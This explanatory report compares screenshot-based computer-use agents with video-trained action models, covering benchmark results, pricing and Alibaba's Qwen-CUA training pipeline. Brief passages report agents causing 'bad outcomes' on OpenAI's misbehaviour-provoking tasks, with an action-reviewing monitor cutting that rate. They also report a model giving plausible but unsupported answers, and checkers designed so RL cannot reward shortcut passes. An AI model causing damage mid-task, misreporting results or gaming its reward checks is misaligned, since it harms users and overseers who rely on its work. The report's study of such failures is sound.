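# Screenshot agents and video-trained action models as paths to general computer control

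## Two ways to train a machine to use a computer

General computer control is the ability to use any program that a person can use, through the same screen, mouse and keyboard. A programmer automating a program ordinarily avoids the screen and looks for an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the program accepts directly from other software. Much useful software has no public API; OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows as examples. A machine that could work the screen could use such software without one. *Cradle* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states general computer control as its goal and defines the interface as screenshots for input and keyboard and mouse operations for output.

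Researchers are building two kinds of system for general computer control. A screenshot agent starts from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The model receives a still picture of the screen, reasons in text, issues one or more actions and then receives a new picture. A video-trained action model learns mainly from recordings of people using computers, and predicts the next mouse movement or key press from the preceding frames. In its purest form, it does not start from a language model.

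### What general computer control requires

Five requirements turn "any program" into something a test can check.

The first test is how well a system handles unfamiliar software, since nobody can train it on every program in advance. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), published in January with the release of an early screenshot agent, includes a small table of trials. The agent built a shopping list in a to-do app in all 10 attempts, but formatted text in an online HTML editor in only 4 of 10. OpenAI attributed the failures partly to an interface that rarely appeared in the model's training and partly to clumsy text editing. The scores are old, but this kind of gap between familiar and unfamiliar software is still worth looking for.

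The system must also finish long tasks, where it has to keep track of what it did an hour ago and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. And it must handle screens that change on their own. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024) compares the model's view of the screen to a flipbook and warns that the model could miss brief actions and notifications between screenshots.

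Reliability means getting the same task right on every run, however the user phrases it. In OpenAI's trials, the agent found a suitable concert hall 8 times in 10 when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and 3 times in 10 when it did not. Finally, the agent has to do the work in an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AppAgent-Claw*, object that agents of this kind call a large model at every step of every run, which makes them slow, expensive and inconsistent. Steelman Labs, a start-up, says in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that it is currently easier to do the work yourself. The company has an interest in that verdict because it is building a rival design.

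These requirements pull against each other. An agent that checks its work after every click will make fewer mistakes and take longer over them.

### One web form, handled two ways

Suppose a user wants a machine to fill in a short web form by typing the surname "Park" into a field, ticking a box and pressing Submit.

In a screenshot agent, software called a harness delivers the model's observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model with the user's request. The model writes out some reasoning and locates the surname field in the picture, a step known as grounding. It returns a short list of actions, for example to left-click 405 pixels from the left edge and 157 from the top, type "Park" and take a new screenshot. The harness executes them in order and sends back the new picture. If the name is in the right field,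 the model returns a click on the box and another on Submit, checks the confirmation page and stops.

The big laboratories all describe this loop in much the same way. OpenAI's current developer guide gives the example of a click and a word typed in a search field, and Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for its Gemini models. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model has 17 possible actions and can send several at once. If one fails, the harness skips the rest and reports which ones ran. The model sees nothing between screenshots, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and judge the result, which adds another round trip each time.

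A video-trained action model receives the form as a stream of frames. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of form-filling is 300 frames. The model outputs small actions as it goes, such as moving the cursor slightly right, moving it slightly down, pressing the mouse button and releasing it. Typing "Park" is one action for the screenshot agent but ten events for the video-trained model, because four letter keys and the Shift key each go down and come up again. The video-trained model also takes many frames to move the cursor to the field, so it can correct its course if the page shifts halfway, whereas the screenshot agent names a point and the cursor goes there.

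Song and colleagues convert the stream into the shorter list in a system that records a person's workflow and replays it later. Their software treats two clicks within 0.35 seconds and four pixels of each other as a double click, a button held for half a second as a long press, and a pause of more than 0.8 seconds as a wait. Most of the cursor's path is lost, which doesn't matter for filling in a web form, but the path is most of the task when drawing a curve or steering a car in a game.

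### Four training methods

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from broad data before it is trained for particular tasks. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on web agents at OpenAI in 2016, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the model picks up a great deal of knowledge and, separately, forms general machinery for solving problems (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A model can also be pretrained on video by learning to predict what comes next.

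Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the action a person took in the same situation. It needs recordings of both the screen and the person's inputs. This requirement is awkward because screen recordings on video sites show what happened on the screen but not which keys the person pressed.

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) fills that gap by inferring each action from the frames before and after it. If a "K" appears in a text box, somebody probably pressed K. Some actions are harder to infer. Copying a passage, for example, may leave no visible trace until the person pastes it, so the model needs later frames as well. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how to train an IDM on a modest set of fully recorded sessions, use it to label a huge collection of unlabelled video, and then apply behaviour cloning to the result. OpenAI had earlier used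 the same procedure for Minecraft in its Video PreTraining (VPT) project.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards behaviour that scored well. This requires no demonstrations, but someone must be able to score the outcome, and the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. Web tasks are poorly suited to this method because a single mistake in booking a flight or answering an email can ruin the whole sequence, as Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. An untrained model that acts at random may never receive a reward. This problem, known as sparse reward, dominated the early attempts to teach machines to use computers.

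### Learning from pixels before large language models

OpenAI was already pursuing general computer control in 2016 with *Universe*, a platform meant to let a single agent train on any task that a person can complete with a computer. It consisted of about a thousand games, browser tasks and other programs. The agent saw each program as pixels over a remote desktop and operated it with keyboard and mouse events.

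Reinforcement learning worked well on fast games. On a version of Pong running at four times normal speed, OpenAI's starter agent scored +17 after an hour of training, on a scale from −21 to 21, while human players scored −11. But points come often in Pong, and even for games, a usable score was hard to get. Of the 1,000 Flash games in the release, 100 came with a reward, and OpenAI had to build a neural network to read the scores off the screen. On some of the browser tasks, reinforcement learning ran into difficult exploration problems, which the team overcame by cloning human demonstrations.

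Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) focused on the web in *World of Bits*. They had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate the answers on real websites, and stored the web traffic so that the sites would stay the same for every later attempt. Agents trained with behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

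Later groups looked for ways round the difficulty. Some let the agent act directly on the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured text description of a page, so it no longer had to find anything with a mouse. Others narrowed the choice of actions at each step. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) suspected that the plain method had only lacked data. The original World of Bits study had 17 hours of demonstrations, and agents trained on these by cloning alone solved just 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random. The DeepMind group paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 small web tasks, about 6,300 hours. They then trained one agent on everything, giving cloning and reinforcement learning equal weight.

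The agent matched average human performance across the set of tasks, but neither training method came close on its own. Training with a thousandth of the demonstrations, roughly six hours, brought no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone, and scores were still rising at the full dataset. An agent trained on all the tasks needed less experience with each one than an agent trained only on that task. The team could do only one training run per condition, but the effects were large.

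The agent relied mostly on the DOM rather than on pixels. It received both, and its performance fell by 75% when the researchers removed the DOM but much less when they removed the image. Its vocabulary was also very small, with entries for 370 words and a thousand shared slots for all others. It scored zero on a task that involved finding and deleting a file from a command line. It also scored zero on a memory game with flashing buttons, because it looked at the screen only about twice a second and missed some of the flashes. Humphreys and colleagues had shown that enough demonstrations can overcome sparse reward on small tasks, but not that an agent can run a computer by looking at the screen.

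### What has to come first

Karpathy says his own part in this history was "way too early". He told Patel that a network that starts with nothing and presses keys at random in the hope of a reward will use a vast amount of computing and never make progress. It lacks representations, the internal description of the world that lets a model recognise a booking page before it has booked anything. He thinks these come from pretraining a language model, and that this has to be done before building the agent.

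Patel raised the opposing argument, which he associates with the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Animals make sense of the world without language or labels, so a machine should be able to look at a computer screen and work out what is happening. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution gave it that ability, he said, and pretraining is the crude substitute for evolution available to engineers.

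This is a good argument against random trial and error, but a weaker one for pretraining on text. The 2022 result shows that human demonstrations can also get a learner past sparse reward, though only on very small tasks and with a lot of help from the DOM. A model that learns to predict actions across millions of hours of video is also being pretrained. One can therefore accept Karpathy's point that the representations must come first and still disagree about where to get them.

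Supporters of screenshot agents argue that knowledge and reasoning are the hard part, and that models can already learn them from text. A tax form asks for a country of residence, and a machine that doesn't know what this means will fill it in wrongly however well it moves the mouse. On this view, control is a fairly thin layer that developers can add afterwards. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that computer use mainly lets a model apply cognitive skills it already has, and said it was surprised by how quickly Claude generalised from training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. OpenAI's developers have said much the same about ChatGPT agent, whose computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". According to The Decoder, the team requires a pretrained model that can already do tasks at a basic level, then applies reinforcement learning with a tiny amount of data compared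 with pretraining. One of the developers guessed that the computing power used for training had grown about 100,000-fold since 2017.

Supporters of video-trained action models think that control is a large skill in its own right, and that annotators will never supply enough examples of it. Standard Intelligence, which makes a model named FDM-1, says that the largest open dataset of computer actions contains less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames a second, but people have posted millions of hours of film editing, live programming and game play online. The company compares the need for data to that of GPT-3, which needed internet-scale text to become a general language model. Robotics companies make a similar argument. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) contrasts scarce and expensive robot demonstrations with an "effectively limitless" supply of video.

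The figure of 20 hours overstates the shortage because it leaves out private data. DeepMind had 300 times as much in 2022, but its recordings all showed people doing toy tasks in a browser, and no one has suggested paying annotators to demonstrate every kind of software at that rate. The shortage is real, but it may not matter. If Anthropic's early observation holds up, a model with enough general knowledge needs only a few examples of computer control.

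### A question of degree

The two approaches differ in where the model's starting knowledge comes from and in how it sees and acts. A developer can choose these separately, so many designs fall between the two.

VideoAgentTrek uses an inverse dynamics model (IDM) to extract actions from video, but feeds them to a model that works from screenshots and written reasoning. Steelman Labs wants to keep a large model for planning and have a small, fast one watch the screen continuously and control the mouse. OpenAI now recommends that developers let its model GPT-6 Astra write short programs to operate the interface. The model still looks at screenshots, but a single reply can contain loops and conditions as well as clicks.

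The models' starting knowledge also varies. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) is a world-action model, which predicts both future video frames and the actions that lead to them. The company pretrained it on video, images and audio before adapting it to control, mainly of robots, though it also offers the model for simulators and games. Standard Intelligence transferred nothing from a language model into FDM-1, but included over a trillion tokens of transcripts in the training data, partly so that the model could later learn to follow instructions.

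## GPT-6 Astra and Claude: general models that work from screenshots

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now sell computer control as one ability of a general model, alongside coding, research and writing documents. Only Anthropic began that way, with a beta in October 2024 that added computer control to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which customers already used for other work. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in its own browser and ran on a separate model trained to use computers. Google also had a dedicated model, a version of Gemini 2.5. *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that developers needed that model to build computer-control agents on Gemini until June 2026.

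OpenAI and Google have since moved computer use into their general models. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities* describes a general model that handles spreadsheets, documents and presentations directly. Quiros (2026) announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Google had made computer use a built-in tool of that model.

OpenAI made computer use central to its launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) relays the company's pitch that developers no longer have to build an integration for every program an AI system needs to use. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the model gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". The article describes the demonstration video as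 seamless, "albeit staged". In November Anthropic and OpenAI updated their flagship models to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Scores on short desktop tasks

The longest public record of this progress comes from OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 short tasks on a real desktop. Each task begins with a virtual machine in a fixed state and an instruction, such as to change a setting or edit a spreadsheet. The model works until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A program then grades the result by inspecting the machine, for example by opening the saved file.

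People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. They were students who did not know the programs well, so the score reflects competent newcomers rather than experienced users.

Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude on that original version in October 2024, and OpenAI reported 38.1% for Operator's model three months later. In July 2025 the maintainers published a repaired set of tasks and began to verify results themselves. Operator's model scored 31.3% on the repaired set, so scores from before and after the repair aren't directly comparable. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' results. The table below uses entries from its category for models that work from the screen, without a text description of the interface or the option to write code.

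| Date of result | Model | Kind | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview (Operator's model) | specialised | 50 | 31.3% |
| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | general | 50 | 43.9% |
| 31 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 100 | 62.9% |
| 8 March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 100 | 72.1% |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B (H Company) | specialised | 100 | 80.4% |
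| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | general | 100 | 80.7% |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | general | 100 | 83.4% |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | general | 100 | 86.0% |

The best score in this category roughly doubled in a year. Simular's Agent S3 was the first verified system to pass the human figure, reaching 72.6% in December 2025, but it could write code and chose one of ten attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within a point of the human figure in March 2026, using only the screen and one attempt per task. Several models passed the human figure in April.

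Part of the gain comes from letting the model take more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Operator's model also improved between 15 and 50 steps, from 26.0% to 31.3%, but didn't improve further with 100. Plausibly, the newer model could notice a mistake and recover, while the older one kept repeating it. The leaderboard doesn't record how much time or money the extra steps took.

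Small differences between the top scores mean little. Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run, and H Company's Holo3, which had two, shows a standard deviation of 2.2 points between them. Scores have also stopped climbing quickly. R&D World (2026) collected the companies' own figures in June: 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The later Opus 5 scored 83.4%, the same as Opus 4.8. At this level the remaining failures could come from hard tasks, ambiguous instructions or faulty checks, and the total score doesn't show which. When Yutori last updated its copy in August, the only verified system above Fable 5 was Intelligence Indeed's agent at 90.2%, which could write code as well as click.

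The 86% score shows that a general model can look at an ordinary desktop program, find the right controls and carry out a short instruction about six times in seven. Anthropic's 2024 claim that the models' existing cognitive skills would carry over to the screen looks much more plausible now than it did when the score was 14.9%. The score is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar software, because the tasks are public and use a small set of common programs, so a developer can train on similar tasks without copying the test.

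### Finding the right spot, and finishing the job

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only grounding, the ability to point to the right place in a screenshot when given an instruction. The screenshots are large images of professional programs, and the targets are often tiny, such as one icon in a crowded toolbar. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 92.7% for the new model without tools, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Claude Fable 5.

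That cuts the share of misses by more than two thirds, from about 23% to 7%, and the difference compounds over a long sequence of clicks. If a task needed 20 clicks this difficult and allowed no second tries, a model that hit its target 76.9% of the time would complete it about once in 200 attempts, while one that hit it 92.7% of the time would complete it about once in five. Real tasks are more forgiving because most buttons are bigger and an agent can look again and correct a miss, though that takes time.

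AutomationBench, a test from the automation company Zapier, measures how well models complete business workflows. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4%, well ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (31.4%), Claude Opus 5 (26.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (18.1%), though Astra still fails more often than it succeeds. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a similar score for Opus 5, 26.2%.

OpenAI lists AutomationBench under professional work, not computer use, so the rise from 18.1% to 41.4% doesn't show improvement at using a mouse. The benchmark does show that a model can be very good at short desktop tasks and still fail most business workflows. Claude Fable 5 leads the screen-only category of OSWorld-Verified with 86.0% but scores 17.4% on AutomationBench, completing only about one workflow in six.

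OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld-Verified with much longer tasks, but not on OSWorld-Verified itself. Astra earned a partial score of 72.6%. According to Tabbit, Anthropic reported 77.9% for Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark, but OpenAI objects that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading.

The most recent comparison between the two companies' flagships is on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work that OpenAI counts as computer use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, the latter at a twentieth of the cost. That puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 64.5%. Fable 5.2's score excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model.

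Gemini 4, Google's current series, is harder to rank. The only Google model in OpenAI's September comparison is Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all three of its computer-use entries are blank.

### What people can delegate, and what it costs

OpenAI offers computer use in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Its suggested tasks are mostly chores, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, or researching a topic and drafting an email summary. Codex users can have the model install a program, test it and deal with problems that appear on screen, or click through a new website to check that every feature works.

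GPT-6.2 Astra is meant to do more with specialist software. In *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 郑 (2026) describes a demonstration in which the model built a 3D car chassis for a mountain road, wrote a Python program to calculate how the tyres and suspension would behave, and animated the result in the 3D program Blender. Work like this requires the model to know which parts connect and what moves when it changes one of them, as well as to recognise buttons. 郑 also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human ratings on a test of interactive 3D scenes, but that these ratings do not establish that a simulation is physically correct. Much of the chassis job was programming, so it only partly demonstrates control through the screen.

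Google added computer use to its Gemini Mac app on 19 November 2026, for paying subscribers in the United States. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of a designer who uploads a sketch of a vehicle and asks for a 3D animation. Gemini picks the program, makes a plan and carries out dozens of actions in a background window while the designer does something else. Users choose which programs it may open, can pause it at any time, and approve key actions beforehand. Meta's agent Muse can also operate programs on a Mac, and Muse and OpenAI's Dots can work on a virtual machine in the cloud.

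Anthropic charges developers for Claude's computer use by the token, the unit into which a model divides text and images. When it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November, it cut Fable's price to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and made the model's output up to 30% faster. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, a fifth less than it charged for GPT-6 Astra in September. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. ChatGPT subscribers get the models within their plan's allowance and can buy more usage.

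For an agent, the price of cached input may matter more than either headline figure. At each step, the harness typically resends the model's instructions and the task history, most of which hasn't changed since the previous step. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for repeated input that it can reuse, a twentieth of the ordinary price. As 郑 explains, developers benefit only if they keep the beginning of each request unchanged and add new material at the end.

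Speed has also improved, though from a low base. OpenAI simulated the delays in OSWorld 2.0 tasks and estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is acceptable for background work but much too slow for someone waiting for the result. On web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark, Astra with a faster version of the Codex harness finished 1.9 times as quickly as the previous combination of model and harness.

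It is much less clear how many people use these systems. OpenAI's announcement describes what users can delegate but not how many do. Forlini wrote in September 2026 that having an AI operate the computer was still not a mainstream part of most people's work, nearly two years after Anthropic's beta. Google's Mac release came two months later, and in only one country.

### How far to trust it

Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, tested Claude Fable 5 on 100 tasks across live websites, including searches, forms, PDFs and downloaded files. The company sells its own products but has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that the model passed 80 tasks, 12 more than GPT-5.5, the next best. It averaged just under seven minutes per task. Of the 20 failures, 16 were wrong answers and four hit the 30-minute limit.

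Fable sometimes picked out the wrong fact, confused two similar entities or gave an answer that its own record of the session did not fully support. In a few cases the wrong answer looked plausible. GPT-5.5 more often left multi-part tasks unfinished. Wrong answers are more worrying than unfinished tasks, which a user is likely to notice.

Fable, the stronger model, failed 11 tasks that GPT-5.5 passed. Of the 100 tasks, both models passed only 57 and both failed nine. Some of the difference between them is probably luck, since a second run of the same model would also give different results, but that inconsistency is itself a problem for anyone who wants the same job done correctly every day.

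The 100 tasks cost $580.87, or $7.26 per success. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* lists the prices behind that total as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At the rates for Fable 5.2, the same number of tokens would cost about $465. Paying $5 or $6 for a task that takes a person ten minutes saves little money, particularly if somebody has to check the answer. The trial is also weak evidence about control from pixels alone, because Browser Use's library can give a model a text list of the page's elements.

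An agent can also do damage on the way to a correct result. OpenAI built a set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and ran several models on it with the same generic harness. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 22.0% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 18.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. Adding a second system that reviews the agent's actions reduced Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. The ranking should be read with some caution, because OpenAI designed the test and its own new model had the lowest rate. The drop for Sol is more informative, because it shows how much of such a product's safety can come from the software around the model. It also helps explain why Google asks users to approve key actions.

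### The argument from the record

Supporters of this approach can point out that the scores rose as the companies improved their models in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists computer use, coding and long knowledge work among the gains from a single upgrade. OpenAI's specialised model trailed the general Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 12 points on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, and general models have taken most of the top places since. If control improves with every general upgrade, a separate model trained on millions of hours of video starts to look like an unnecessary expense.

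Anthropic now makes a similar case for robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot from camera images better than most systems built for the purpose, and that it did some physical tasks for which it had no specific training. Video-trained models ought to be strongest at continuous movement, so this result challenges them more seriously than another point or two on a desktop test would, although some specialised systems remain ahead.

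GPT-6 Astra is a general model, but OpenAI says it also gave the model targeted training for professional environments. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (OpenAI, 2026) describes working with a maker of contract-management software to turn its customers' workflows into training tasks. OpenAI plans to do the same with a small number of other software firms. This work is slow because it covers one kind of software at a time, and OpenAI is betting that the habits the model learns from a few well-chosen partners will carry over to other software. As 郑 points out, OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-6.2, so outsiders cannot rule out that the training data included recordings of people using computers.

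H Company specialised Holo3 for computer use, and in April 2026 the model beat every general model then on the verified board. Its name indicates that it has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time, which is small by current standards. Holo3 is still a screenshot agent, so its result is not evidence for training on video. The result suggests that short desktop tasks need less general intelligence than the largest models' scores imply, and that direct training in control can make up for much of what a smaller model lacks.

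The companies have therefore shown that short office tasks, where much of the difficulty is knowing what menu items mean, don't require a special video-trained model. These tests also suit the screenshot design well. In OSWorld-Verified, the screen mostly stays the same until the agent acts, so a model can think for twenty seconds before a click without hurting its score. In ScreenSpot-Pro, the model only has to pick one point on a still image. Neither tests following a moving object, adjusting a drag halfway or reacting within a fraction of a second, which are the skills a model would be expected to learn from continuous video.

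## Qwen-CUA: how a screenshot agent is trained

The leading American laboratories publish little about how they train their screenshot agents, but Alibaba has published much more. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), an August technical report by the company's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, describes the model's controls, data, training runs and computing budget. XLANG Lab also maintains OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test used for the report's headline score.

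### What the model sees and can do

Qwen-CUA starts from a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Only about 17 billion of them are active for any one token, so the model takes less compute to run than its size suggests. It observes the computer only through screenshots, without access to the DOM, a command line or the accessibility data that operating systems provide for screen readers.

The model can use the keyboard to type text, press a key or key combination, and hold or release a key. It can use the mouse to move to a point, click any of the three buttons, double-click or triple-click, drag to a point, hold or release the left button, and scroll in either direction. Four more actions let it request a new screenshot, wait for the screen to update, ask the user for information or confirmation, and end the task by declaring success or failure.

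Every screenshot adds to the history that the model has to process before its next action, so the harness keeps at most 20. When the 21st arrives, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a short text placeholder but keeps the reasoning and actions the model wrote at those steps. Because it removes ten at a time, the beginning of the request stays the same for the next nine steps, while the count grows from 11 back to 20, and the server can reuse earlier computation. The drawback is that a number visible only in screenshot 5 is gone by step 21 unless the model wrote it down.

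The report doesn't include a test of whether 20 screenshots is the right limit. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried several limits on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, and it did best with five. It scored 58.9% on OSWorld with five screenshots, 56.4% with one and 56.8% with 15. The differences were much larger on one task, saving open blog articles as PDFs named after their titles. The agent succeeded in seven of eight attempts with five screenshots, but in none with one, eight or 15. With one, it failed to rename the files, and with eight or more it repeated actions in a loop. A larger model may handle a longer history better, but nobody has published the comparison.

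### Tasks that a program can check

Each reinforcement learning task needs an instruction, a starting state that the system can restore, and a program that inspects the result and returns a reward between 0 and 1. Alibaba built about 40,000 of these tasks. A desktop has no built-in way to tell whether someone formatted a spreadsheet correctly, whereas a maths problem comes with an answer to compare against. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate that writing one such task by hand takes an expert hours.

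A program that opens the saved file gives the same verdict every time and takes almost no compute to run. Using another model to judge from the final screenshot whether the task looks finished would be easier, but that model sometimes passes failed attempts, and reinforcement learning would then reward the agent for them.

Alibaba's method for creating tasks builds on CUA-Gym, which has several of the same authors. In CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues use two coding agents. The first writes two scripts, one to create the starting state and one to create the correctly finished state. The second writes the checking program without seeing those scripts, because otherwise it tends to check how the first agent built the answer instead of whether the task is done. The system accepts a task only if both scripts run, the checker gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and the checker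 contains no known shortcut, such as awarding credit merely because a file exists. The agents have up to five rounds to agree. Several language models then vote on whether the task is clear and fair, and a strong agent attempts it to confirm that it can be solved.

This process produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications. Real websites are poorly suited to training because they require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset. An imitation mail program can start one task with an empty inbox and the next with a backlog, and thousands of agents can use it at once without seeing each other's changes.

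Alibaba added specialist and little-known desktop programs, as well as two harder kinds of task. In one, the instruction omits information that the agent has to get by asking a simulated user. In the other, a long workflow spans several programs and is divided into phases, each with its own check.

For some of the data, the company still had human annotators record whole workflows on personalised desktops and in professional software such as CAD programs and Blender, where an agent would rarely discover the right method from a reward at the end of the task. The recordings contained actions but no detailed reasoning, so a model wrote a rationale for each step afterwards, and the team filtered out rationales that didn't fit the screen or the action. The report doesn't give the number of human recordings.

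### Imitation first, then practice

Mid-training follows pretraining and prepares the model for later specialisation. The report doesn't describe the data for this stage, so outsiders can't tell whether it included video. Supervised fine-tuning then applies behaviour cloning to demonstrations by people and by other models, called teachers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on the checkable tasks.

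Alibaba ran the last two stages several times. After each round, the team looked for tasks and programs the model still failed on, collected better demonstrations of them, and trained a new model from the same mid-training checkpoint. Each new model therefore benefited from the better data without keeping the side effects of earlier training.

The checking program also selects demonstrations for training. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their tasks, discarded every attempt that failed the check, and trained their own models to imitate the 3,578 that remained. Imitation alone did not improve the smaller of their two models, whose OSWorld-Verified score went from 54.5% to about 53%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 62.1%.

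Lv and colleagues used their agent's attempts to create new tasks. When the agent failed, the system found its first wrong step and split the task into easier ones. When the agent succeeded, the system combined related tasks into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

Much of an agent's training can therefore come from its own attempts, but the demonstrations often come from a stronger model. CUA-Gym used an Anthropic model for its demonstrations, and Alibaba doesn't say which models it used.

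### One episode, from instruction to reward

One spreadsheet instruction in CUA-Gym is to strike through every line item whose status is "cancelled". Suppose Qwen-CUA's reinforcement learning includes this task.

Before the run begins, the current model attempts each task eight times, and the team keeps only the tasks with at least one success and at least one failure. The model therefore practises only on tasks it can already sometimes do. Together with the earlier imitation, this filter deals with the sparse rewards that stalled agents in 2017.

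During training, the system restores the spreadsheet on 20 separate virtual machines and starts an attempt on each. The model works in the usual loop of screenshots and actions, and may select the first cancelled item, open the formatting menu and find the strikethrough option. The attempt ends when the model signals that it has finished, or after 100 turns. The checker then inspects the file. If the task allows partial credit, striking through half the items could earn 0.5.

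The system takes the first 16 attempts that ran without a technical fault and compares them with one another. An attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others, is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four of the 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the failed ones. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

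All reasoning and actions in an attempt receive the same advantage. Training therefore penalizes a sensible first click if the attempt fails, and the method relies on such clicks appearing more often in successes than in failures over many attempts. Long attempts don't fit in the model's context, so the system splits them into segments, removes old screenshots as it does in normal use, and gives each segment the attempt's full reward.

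Another rule limits how far the model can move from the version that made the attempts. If the model has become twice as likely to write a token, the weight on that token's update drops from 1 to about 0.79, or 0.77 for a below-average attempt. The weight drops slightly more for below-average attempts because lowering one token's probability raises the probability of many others at once, which can destabilise training.

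Each update uses 128 tasks, and a full run has 1,000 updates. The run took about five days on 512 Nvidia H200 processors, with half used for training and half for generating attempts. Up to 2,000 virtual computers were active at a time.

### What the training achieved

The table gives the report's main results. Higher is better, and the comparison models were current in the summer of 2026.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen-CUA | Qwen3.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
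|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | short desktop tasks | 86.2 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 83.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict score | long desktop tasks | 18.5 | 2.5 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| MacAgentBench | Mac programs | 69.2 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 58.4 |
| Gym-Anything | 97 varied programs | 46.3 | 33.1 | 45.6 | 47.3 |
| ScienceBoard | scientific software | 64.5 | 35.5 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| WebArena | working copies of websites | 64.2 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 65.6 |

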